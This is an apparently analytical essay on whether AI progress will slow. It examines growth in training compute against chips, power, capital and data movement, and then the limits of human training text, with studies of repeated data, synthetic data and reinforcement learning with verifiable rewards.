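The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, while that of the largest training run is growing fivefold. The run's share of new capacity must therefore double every year. If that share starts at 1 percent, it reaches 25 percent after 4.6 years, and two years later the run would need every new chip in the world.

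The 1 percent starting share is only an assumption, and the result also depends heavily on the growth rate. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for growth in training compute is fourfold to sixfold a year. The share would reach 25 percent in 6.9 years at fourfold growth and in 3.7 years at sixfold. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a frontier run used about 2.5 percent of all installed capacity while it was operating. From that starting point, the share would reach 25 percent in about three years, in 2028, if training compute grew fivefold a year and installed capacity grew 2.3-fold.

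A single training run could plausibly use at most about a quarter of the available computing capacity. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI guessed that the best-supplied company might hold a third of that capacity and put 80 percent of its share into training, or about 26 percent of the total. Once training runs reach that share, they can grow only as fast as total capacity. Growth would continue, but it would slow from fivefold to about 2.5-fold.

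AI developers could postpone a slowdown in several ways. They could take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may raise their shares rapidly for a few years, after which further scaling "would require an economic transformation". Developers could also use more of their existing compute for final training runs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains that most research compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released, though cutting the experiments would slow the search for better methods. Developers could also train for longer than two months.

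These are mostly one-off gains. Because the share doubles every year, a company that gives its final run four times as much of its compute postpones the limit by two years. Only faster growth in chip supply would remove the problem, but growth in new capacity slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold afterward. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing since then, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

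### The projections for 2030, and how 2026 compares

In 2024, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, and GPT-4 was about as far ahead of GPT-2. Epoch reached the figure by estimating the largest run that each constraint would allow. Leaving aside training data, the estimates were:

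| Constraint | Largest feasible run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity, at a single campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity, with sites across the US linked together | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Time to move data within the run | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The 2025 Epoch AI report extrapolated the trend to about 10^29 FLOP by 2030. This is half the earlier figure, but the difference is small given how wide the ranges are.

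As of 2026, the largest known training run was for Grok 4, released in mid-2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. The 2024 study started from 5 × 10^25 FLOP and assumed fourfold annual growth, which would have produced a run of that size in early 2026, so growth was somewhat ahead of the projection when Grok 4 appeared. It is hard to tell whether growth has stayed ahead, because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use.

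Training compute needs to grow only 2.6-fold a year from Grok 4's level to reach 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, and 3-fold a year to reach 2 × 10^29. Both projections could therefore hold even if most of the slowdown expected from the chip-share calculation occurs. If compute grows fivefold a year, the first 10^29 FLOP run would arrive in late 2028.

The hardware for the next large step already exists. The biggest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips. Running all of it for 100 days at 40 percent of peak speed would give about 10^28 FLOP with 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed. That is 20 times the computation used to train Grok 4 and already at the bottom of the range that Epoch gave for a single campus in 2030. The calculation is generous because SpaceXAI rents out part of the site and may never use it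 as one training cluster.

The next step after that will take longer, because a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. The record for computing capacity at one site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, but Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expects growth to return to the trend, with Meta's Hyperion site reaching the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. A pause in record-breaking sites during 2027 would therefore be weak evidence of a lasting slowdown. Companies have already started most of the large sites that could open before 2029, so a fall in investment today would take a couple of years to affect training runs.

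### Electricity

The cluster that trained Llama 3.1 needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power it would need. Chips would become four times as energy-efficient, the switch to 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency again, and runs would last three times as long, spreading the same energy over more days. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, which Epoch rounded to 6 gigawatts.

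If training runs stay at around two months, the last of these savings disappears and the power requirement rises to about 17 gigawatts. A later forecast by Epoch AI and the power-industry research institute EPRI estimated that the largest runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts. Seventeen gigawatts would be under 4 percent of average US generation in 2023, but it would be extraordinary for a single customer, since large aluminium smelters draw about one gigawatt.

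The biggest AI sites of 2026 are close to one gigawatt, and the size of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that pace, a single site would reach 6 gigawatts in late 2028 and 17 in early 2030. Developers can also link several sites, since the sites only need to exchange updates after each batch of training data.

Money is unlikely to stop AI developers from getting the power they need. Epoch estimated in 2024 that building and running gas plants for a cluster would cost about 20 percent as much as its chips, rising to 40 percent by 2030 as chips get cheaper. Delays are a bigger problem. A gas or solar plant can be built in under two years, but a transmission line takes about ten, new plants wait an average of five years for a connection to the US grid, and transformers can take two years to arrive. Epoch therefore thought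 power was the constraint most likely to limit growth first. It also thought power would be easier to expand than chip production, because the energy industry has many suppliers and has built on this scale before.

### Chips and memory

Chip factories can already print far more AI processors than the industry can finish. Nvidia's expected 2024 output of H100 processors would have used only about 5 percent of the capacity of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. The shortages were in advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and in the high-bandwidth memory itself, which makers had nearly sold out until 2026.

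Epoch AI expected packaging and memory production to expand by 30 to 100 percent a year, and each year's new chips to be 44 percent faster than the previous year's. Multiplying these gives growth of between 1.9-fold and 2.9-fold a year in the computing power of new chips. Actual growth of 2.5-fold a year is in the upper half of that range, so packaging and memory have not held production below what Epoch expected.

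Memory, though, has become the most expensive part of AI chips, making up nearly two thirds of their component cost by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Supply can still jump when a new design arrives. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Because the new chips were more powerful, the computing power it shipped doubled.

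### Capital

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need a cluster equivalent to almost 20 million H100s. Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic cost about $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 each. At that price, the larger cluster would cost about $1 trillion. If whole data centres became cheaper as fast as their chips do, four years of progress would cut that to about $200 billion. Epoch used a different method in April 2025 and also projected a cost of $200 billion for the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030, as PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports.

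Companies are already spending at roughly this scale. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, the companies would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding. In a case study of Anthropic, however, Epoch concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

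In the longer run, the size of the economy limits spending on computing. US investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4 percent of GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share. Epoch AI (2025) estimates that the Apollo programme took 0.8 percent at its peak and the Manhattan Project 0.4 percent. If chip capacity grows 2.5-fold a year while a dollar buys 1.49 times as much capacity each year, spending on chips grows about 1.7-fold a year. If investment in computing infrastructure grew at that rate, it would reach 10 percent of today's US GDP in under four years. Investors might accept this if AI were by then doing a large part of the economy's work. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so a system that could replace even a modest fraction of their labour would justify trillions of dollars in investment. Without earnings from AI on that scale, spending growth will have to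 slow around 2030 at the latest.

The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that a scale-up like that of the six years after ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years. Frozen budgets would produce close to the same slowdown, since compute would then grow 1.49-fold a year, which is four times slower than fivefold growth. The scenario is coherent, but it requires AI revenues to stop supporting larger budgets within about three years, and the 2026 spending figures don't show that yet.

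### Moving data within a run

Even unlimited chips and money could not make a training run arbitrarily large, because some of the work has to happen in sequence. A model processes its data in batches and adjusts its weights after each one, so a batch cannot start until the previous one is finished. Within a batch, signals pass through the network's layers one at a time, first forward and then back.

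Epoch AI estimated that each layer of a model needs at least 120 millionths of a second per batch, however many chips share the work. A model with 700 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter in batches of 60 million tokens, needs about 230 million batches. To finish in nine months, it can spend only a tenth of a second on each batch, enough for about 850 layers. Epoch took this as roughly the largest model that could finish training in that time, using 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Spreading each calculation over many servers slows communication and lowers the limit to about 7 × 10^30 FLOP, which is still 35 times the compute of the training run Epoch projected for 2030.

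However, data movement makes training runs less efficient well before it makes them impossible. Longterm Wiki summarises another Epoch paper as finding that runs above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP become inefficient on current hardware, because the chips spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic. That is only twice the size of the hypothetical Colossus 2 run and a tenth of the 2030 projection. Larger batches or faster connections between chips would help. If neither comes in time, developers could still train bigger models but would get less useful work from each chip.

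### Spending compute on answers

Developers can also improve results by using more inference compute, letting a model reason for longer or try a problem several times. Epoch AI estimates that ten times the inference compute gives about the same improvement as ten times the training compute. A company pays for training once, but for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

Suppose a model uses $1 of inference compute per task, and that spending another $1 billion on training would let it do the same task for 10 cents. The extra training pays for itself after about 1.1 billion tasks. A company that expects to run fewer tasks than that should keep paying for the extra inference compute instead.

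Epoch uses the same exchange rate to argue that companies will keep scaling both training and inference compute. If a tenfold increase in one can replace a tenfold increase in the other, the result depends on their product. A company using 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could get the same result from 10 and 10, cutting its total from 101 units to 20. For a fixed product, the total is smallest when the two are equal. Actual budgets are fairly close to an even split, with 60 to 80 percent going to inference. The argument fails if the exchange rate does not hold, for example because a model cannot solve a problem however long it thinks.

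The cost of a task rises at least in proportion to the number of tokens the model produces, so ten times as much reasoning costs about ten times as much. Long tasks can also add disproportionate delays. Epoch found that the time GPT-5.6 takes to begin its answer rises with the square of the context length, so doubling the length quadruples the wait, while for two recent Claude models the rise was nearly proportional. Difficult work is already noticeably expensive, with a budget of up to $150 for Claude Fable 5 on each Remote Labor Index project.

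Once AI reaches a level of performance, the price of that performance falls quickly. Epoch AI estimates the fall at 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, a $150 task would cost about $17 a year later. Better use of existing chips explains part of this. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power behind it grew 2.6-fold.

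### Whether progress slows from 2027

The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. In a 2025 report, Epoch expected training and inference compute to each keep growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030, and capabilities to improve as a result.

The rising cost of inference is the best reason to expect an early slowdown. Before reasoning models, a model used very little compute on each answer, so the first few tenfold increases were cheap. Each further tenfold increase multiplies a cost that is no longer small. If much of the progress since late 2024 came from these increases, progress should slow when customers refuse to pay for the next one, even if training runs keep growing. Similarly, a developer can increase the compute used for reinforcement learning a hundredfold at little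 cost while it is a small part of training, but once it takes up most of the training budget, it can grow only as fast as that budget.

Epoch replies that longer reasoning and larger training runs support each other. Reinforcement learning made extra inference compute far more effective, and it worked only once the underlying models were large enough. Using more compute for reinforcement learning also keeps improving the resulting models. In 2025, the spending plans of AI developers and chipmakers were consistent with the trend continuing until at least 2028.

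Epoch has the stronger case on hardware supply for 2027, but its claim that inference will not take compute away from training is weak. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports estimates by two of its own researchers that the supply of tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand appears to be growing about tenfold. If that continues, AI companies will be increasingly tempted to move chips from training to serving paying customers. High demand also brings in revenue to buy new chips, but they take two years to arrive. The shortage could therefore slow training in 2027 or 2028 even if Epoch is right about 2030. The ECI was still rising in a straight line in September 2026, but it cannot yet settle the disagreement because Ord's forecast is about later years.

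### How much a slowdown would delay longer tasks

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A. The growth rate of the horizon is then

g_Y = γ(g_C + g_A)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when C × A rises by 1 percent. They also assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute as well. In the long run, algorithms then improve at a fixed multiple k of the rate at which compute for experiments grows. If compute for experiments and for training grow together,

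g_Y = γ(1 + k)g_C

so the growth of the horizon is proportional to the growth of compute. A slowdown therefore has two effects, because it reduces both the size of the models and the rate at which researchers find better ways to train them. With the paper's estimates of γ (0.454) and k (0.95), the horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute. If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth. Treating researchers as a separate input softens this only slightly, to a fall of about 45 percent.

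Whitfill and colleagues tested the assumption that γ is constant using two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top. They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and they call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

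They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans as reported in 2025, which imply that compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks with 50 percent success in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80 percent success seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown starts. If the flattening in the data is real, the delays would be longer, and even week-long tasks would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

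Those dates assume METR's original seven-month doubling time, but horizons have since grown faster. The table applies the proportional rule to the newer estimates. It starts from a horizon of 16 hours in April 2026, pairs a 129-day doubling time with fivefold growth in compute, and assumes that growth in all research compute slows from that date.

| Growth in compute | Doubling time of the horizon | Month-long tasks at 50 percent |
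|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | 129 days | June 2027 |
| 2.5-fold a year, the pace of new chip capacity | 227 days | May 2028 |
| 1.49-fold a year, with frozen budgets | 521 days | early 2031 |

A slowdown that begins in 2028 would come too late to affect the first row, but it would delay AI's progress to tasks longer than a month. Even with frozen budgets, AI would be able to complete month-long software tasks within five years.

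Recent trends cast some doubt on strict proportionality. Training compute has grown at about the same rate since 2020, yet the time horizon has doubled faster since 2023 than before. Something other than training compute growth must have caused the speedup, and reasoning models are the obvious candidate. Another advance of that kind could offset a slowdown in compute. But if reasoning models brought only a temporary boost, 129 days is too optimistic a starting point, and every date in the table is too early.

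## How much training data is left, and whether human data sets a ceiling

Under the scaling formulas, better models need more text as well as more compute. If model size and text grow in equal proportion, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text. But in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that web text grows by only 3 percent a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold each year.

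A shortage of text would slow progress. If the designer-limit argument is right about data, progress would stop near the best human performance, even with more text of the same kind.

### How much public text exists

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the supply. The estimate starts from Google's index of about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index should hold roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion and a range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Most of that range comes from the number of pages, which could be from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

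They then adjust for quality and repetition. Much of the web is junk, and they conclude from filtering experiments that developers can use only 10 to 40 percent of it without hurting the model. But a model can also train on the same text several times, which they count as multiplying the supply by three to five. Taking the middle of each range (20 percent and fourfold) turns 510 trillion tokens into about 400 trillion. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised paper, gives a figure of about 300 trillion "effective" tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

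The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for training on the same text more than once. The distinct, usable text behind it is only about 100 trillion tokens, so multiplying 300 trillion by four to allow for rereading counts the repetition twice. Educating Silicon's blog post *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) gives an independent and admittedly crude guess of 60 to 160 trillion tokens for high-quality web text in all languages, which is close to the 100 trillion figure. In 2025 Epoch AI was still using a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens for the stock of public text.

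Villalobos and colleagues expected a single training run to use the whole supply in 2028, with an 80 percent chance of a date between 2026 and 2032. In 2022 they had expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They revised their forecast for two reasons. Other researchers had shown that well-filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. Other researchers had also shown that models can benefit from training on the same text more than once. The supply therefore depends on what developers know how to use, so the date could move again.

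### What large training runs would need

If a developer uses C = 6ND and 20 tokens per parameter, the number of tokens needed is

D = √(20C/6)

The table compares the results with the 300 trillion effective tokens. Its last column is for developers who train a smaller model on more text so that it is cheaper to run. For the same compute, using five times as many tokens per parameter requires √5, or about 2.2, times as much text.

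| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Share of the stock | Tokens at 100 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 41 trillion | 14% | 91 trillion |
| 10^27 | 58 trillion | 19% | 129 trillion |
| 10^28 | 183 trillion | 61% | 408 trillion |
| 10^29 | 577 trillion | 192% | 1,291 trillion |
| 2 × 10^29 | 816 trillion | 272% | 1,826 trillion |

At 20 tokens per parameter, the stock is large enough for a run of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. Starting from Grok 4's level, runs will reach that size around the start of 2028 if compute grows fivefold a year, or in the second half of 2029 if it grows 2.6-fold. At 100 tokens per parameter, the stock runs out at a fifth of that compute, which runs would reach around the end of 2026 with fivefold growth. These dates are uncertain because the estimate of the stock has a wide interval. A stock of 100 trillion tokens would limit runs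 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP, while 1,000 trillion would be enough for any run projected for 2030.

The datasets developers have disclosed are much smaller. Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Lockwood lists 36 trillion for the Chinese model Qwen-3-max. Willison (2026) reports 45 trillion for Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, but that number includes images, audio and video. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70 percent of them from a collection Nvidia had already published.

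According to Epoch AI, training datasets have historically grown 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, they would have grown from Llama 3's level to about 140 trillion tokens by July 2026. Either growth has slowed, or the companies with the largest datasets don't disclose their sizes. The move towards reinforcement learning would explain some slowing, since it uses much less human text per unit of compute. The table's figures are calculated as if all compute went into pretraining, so they probably overstate the demand for data.

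### How much a shortage would cost

A developer who runs short of text can train a larger model on the text available. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much higher the loss would be than with enough text. With 816 trillion fresh tokens, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would train a 41-trillion-parameter model to a loss 0.0162 above the formula's minimum.

Suppose instead that there are only 100 trillion distinct tokens, that the model reads them five times, and that each repeated token is worth half a fresh one. The text is then worth 300 trillion fresh tokens, but the run has to process 500 trillion, which leaves enough compute for 67 trillion parameters. The formula gives a loss of 0.0181 above the floor, the same as a run with 55 percent of the compute and enough fresh text. Making up the difference would take four or five months if compute grows fivefold a year,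 or about seven and a half months if it grows 2.6-fold.

A shortage of this size would be a minor problem at first, but it would get worse. With a text supply equivalent to 300 trillion tokens, the loss stays at least 0.0106 above the floor, however large the model. Epoch AI calculates that training larger models on a fixed 300 trillion tokens could match the gains from up to about 100 times more compute with enough data, after which progress would plateau.

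These figures are probably too low, because the formula wrongly treats its two penalties as independent. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the penalty for limited text grows with model size.

### Reading the same text again

Whether repeated text is worth half as much as fresh text is something researchers can measure. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that up to four passes over the same text (four epochs) did about as well as fresh text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, put a price on each repeat by asking how much fresh text would have brought the same improvement. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh ones. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to one half after a number of passes

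R = 2.7(D/N)^0.24

where D includes the repeats. At 20 tokens per parameter this is about 5.5 passes, and at 300 it is about 10.6. Reading a text 5.5 times at that average value is like having 1 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 3.25 times as much text. That falls inside the threefold to fivefold range that Villalobos and colleagues had assumed, although Chai and Xiong's main experiments used models of at most 361 million parameters.

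Past that point, repeating the data harms the model. Chai and Xiong's fit predicts that, with half a billion distinct tokens, error is lowest for a model of 164 million parameters trained on them for 5.3 passes. More passes or parameters make predictions on new text worse, because the model increasingly memorises its training text.

Better training methods can move this limit. Kim and colleagues raised weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small and so discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. Error then kept falling as they enlarged the model. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which lowered the error further. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the two techniques combined. Xu and colleagues added a second training task, predicting the next token when some of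 the earlier ones are hidden, and estimate that it helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much text.

If the factor of 5.17 held at the scale of the web, the 300 trillion effective tokens would be equivalent to about 1,550 trillion, more than enough for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. It is far from certain to hold, because the experiments used only 200 million tokens, one 500,000th of the distinct usable web, and the factor compares the best each method could achieve with unlimited compute. Still, researchers had little reason to look for such methods while fresh text was plentiful, so better methods than these first attempts probably exist.

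### Licensed text, private text, pictures and video

Developers also buy text. According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, some deals run to hundreds of millions of dollars. Educating Silicon's estimates give a sense of how much there is outside ordinary web pages:

| Source | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Every distinct book | 21 trillion |
| Speech in YouTube videos | 7 trillion |
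| US federal court documents | 2.7 trillion |
| Academic articles | 1 trillion |
| Facebook posts | 140 trillion |
| Stored instant messages | 650 trillion |
| Stored email | 1,200 trillion |

The first four rows add up to about 32 trillion tokens, a third of the distinct usable web. Openly licensed text is scarcer still. Willison (2024) describes Common Corpus, apparently the largest openly licensed collection at the time, as having just over 2 trillion tokens. Licensing can therefore add good material in particular fields but adds little to the total.

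The large reserves of remaining text are private. Using people's messages would violate their privacy and invite lawsuits, and the text is split among competing companies. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using all the non-public text on social platforms and messaging apps would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half. Paying people to write is no better, since ten million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words a year at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

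Pictures and video are harder to assess. Counting an image or a second of video as 30 tokens, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock at 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, and concluded that this was too little to prevent a bottleneck. Epoch AI was more optimistic in its 2025 report, suggesting that such material might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more. Both estimates depend on the conversion into tokens, which doesn't measure how much a model learns about, say, contract law from a second of video. The value of this material for language tasks is mostly unknown, and Epoch acknowledges that it is uncertain whether training on it will help.

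### The argument that a student of human work cannot pass its teachers

Even if developers find enough text, the argument that human data sets a ceiling still stands. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, so a perfect predictor would produce what people would have written, which is no better than the best of them could do. On this argument, the model's ability cannot exceed the best human ability in its training text.

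Predicting text can require more ability than writing it, so training on human text does not by itself limit a model to human ability. A scientist writing a laboratory report can read the result off an instrument, but a model that predicts the result before seeing it must work it out from the description of the experiment, which the scientist may have been unable to do. Similarly, someone can compile a table of large numbers and their prime factors by multiplying primes together, which is easy, but a model that reads each number first must factor it to predict what follows, which is hard. Text also comes from millions of authors, so a model that predicts all of it well needs the knowledge of chemists, historians and many others, which no single author had.

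This reply is sound, but it shows only that the training task has no built-in stopping point at the level of the people who wrote the training text. Real models may still not get past that level, since a model can reach a low average error while failing on the rare passages that require superhuman ability. A model with such an ability also might not display it, because a good predictor asked to continue a mediocre essay will match its quality.

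Another reply is that a model can do better than the people it learned from by leaving out their mistakes. Even if every chess player blunders often, the right move in a position will be the most common one if many players find it and the rest each make a different mistake. A model that has learned how often players choose each move can play the most common one every time.

### A chess player better than its training games

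Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this second reply in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models, with 50 million parameters, on records of games from the chess site Lichess. The models saw only the written moves and the outcome of each game, not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned only from games between players rated up to 1000, another from games up to 1300, and a third from games up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish to determine its rating.

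The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely choice. At temperature τ, the model raises each option's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a model gives the best move a probability of 40 percent and three blunders 20 percent each, it plays the best move 40 percent of the time at a temperature of 1. This rises to 57 percent at 0.5 and 99.7 percent at 0.1.

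With the temperature close to zero, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500, though the paper also gives about 1450 for the first model. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 93 percent of the points against one rated 1000. The training games contained no player that good. At a temperature of 1, the advantage disappeared. Zhang and colleagues had proved that it would in a simplified setting where every expert is equally likely to have supplied any given move. In that setting, a model at a temperature of 1 reproduces the average of its experts, which cannot beat the best of them.

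The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think that the games were not diverse enough. They measured how much players' choices varied in common positions and found less variation in the stronger datasets. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but perhaps 1500 players share the same gaps in knowledge. If most players make the same mistake, a model that plays the most common move would make it every time.

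Another explanation is that a network of this size may not be able to play better than about 1500 without being given the board position, since all three models ended up around that rating or below. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Either way, the result refutes the claim that a system can never beat the people it imitates, but not much more. Zhang and colleagues say they have shown only the removal of errors, with no evidence of solutions that a human expert could not have devised, and a rating of 1500 is well below master level. The result is consistent with a weaker claim, that a pure imitator can combine what people know and avoid their individual slips but can't go beyond what they collectively know. To go further, it would need to learn from something other than human work.

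### Training on generated text

Developers can also train models on text that models generate, called synthetic data. By 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Synthetic data would end the shortage if it were as good as human text.

Careless training on model-generated data can make models worse. Villalobos and colleagues cite a result by Shumailov and colleagues (2023), now usually called model collapse. When each generation of a model learns from the previous generation's output, the results become steadily more uniform and less realistic. Rare material disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a million, and a model reproduces this rate exactly. If the model writes a million documents for its successor, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the fact, and once it is missing it can't come back.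 After five such generations, the chance that it is gone is 73 percent.

The calculation assumes that developers discard the human text at each generation, which no sensible developer would do. If the original document stays in the training data, every generation can learn the fact from it. Several studies cited by Villalobos and colleagues, including one by Shumailov and colleagues, found that mixing in human data or making the data more diverse reduces the damage. Collapse is therefore a serious objection to replacing human text with generated text, but a weak objection to combining the two. A milder form of the problem remains, because the web contains a growing amount of AI writing that developers would have to identify before they could exclude it.

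Mixing generated text with human text prevents a loss, but generated text may also teach a model something new by spelling out what human text leaves implicit. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) reports a test of two 8-billion-parameter models, each given the same 10 billion tokens of documents and trained for 40 billion tokens in total. One model trained on the documents four times, while the other trained on them once, with generated step-by-step reasoning added. The first levelled off or improved slowly as it ran out of new text, but the second kept improving, especially at mathematics. Some of this gain may have come from what the model that generated the reasoning had learned in its own training, so the comparison doesn't prove that the documents alone contained that much more to learn.

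The other answer is to generate many attempts at a problem and keep the ones that work. A computer can often check a solution far more easily than it can find one, and the check adds information that was in neither the human text nor the model.

### How a model learns from an automatic check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards turns this idea into a training method. It starts with a pretrained model and a set of problems whose answers software can check.

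The model attempts each problem several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. Suppose it makes eight attempts at an equation and two reach the right answer. The checker gives those two a reward of 1 and the rest 0, so the average is 0.25. In a common version of the method, the training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with that average. The two successes are 0.75 above it, so the algorithm adjusts the weights to make every token in them more likely. The six failures are 0.25 below it, so the algorithm makes their tokens less likely, by a smaller amount. It keeps each adjustment small so that the model doesn't lose its other abilities, then repeats the process with new problems.

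Nobody has to show the model how to solve the equation, so its method need not come from human writing. This stage also needs little human data. Epoch AI reports an estimate that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems, from which it generated trillions of tokens of attempts. Programs that learn a game by playing against themselves use no human examples.

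With this method, the model learns nothing when all eight attempts fail, because each attempt is then exactly average. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, eight attempts have a 0.8 percent chance of including a success. If it solves the problem once in a billion tries, waiting for a success is hopeless. Pretraining on human text determines which problems are within reach at the start, so human data might still set the ceiling by limiting which solutions the model can find by chance.

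### Whether this training adds abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, argued that something like this happens. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

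pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. With many attempts, the original models caught up and overtook them.

An invented example shows how this can happen. On a test of 100 problems, the original model has a 10 percent chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems and no chance on the other 20. Training raises the chance to 90 percent on 60 of the 80 but reduces it to zero on the remaining 20. With one attempt per problem, the original model solves 8 problems on average and the trained model solves 54. From 14 attempts on, the original model is ahead, and with enough attempts it solves all 80 while the trained model solves 60. The trained model is far more useful, but it can't solve any problem that the original couldn't. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training of this kind mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already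 do, whereas copying a stronger model's reasoning can add new abilities. Epoch AI treats this as early evidence that synthetic data might have limits, but calls the question uncertain.

There have been two main replies. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that pass@k counts lucky guesses. If the answers to a test are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 63 percent chance of hitting the right one within 1,000 attempts. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained models outperformed the base models. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained for longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that their model solved some problems on which the original failed on every attempt. These results suggest that Yue and colleagues found a feature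 of short training runs rather than of the method. But a finite number of failures can't show that the original model's chance of solving a problem is exactly zero, so the claim that it could already do so, just very rarely, is almost impossible to refute.

The distinction matters less than it seems for judging whether AI will keep improving. Because errors compound over many steps, a more reliable model can finish much longer tasks. A user would reasonably call that a new ability, even if the model never learned a new kind of step. Reliability can also help a model solve harder problems, because a model that has mastered the parts of a difficult solution will find the whole solution more often and can learn from those successes.

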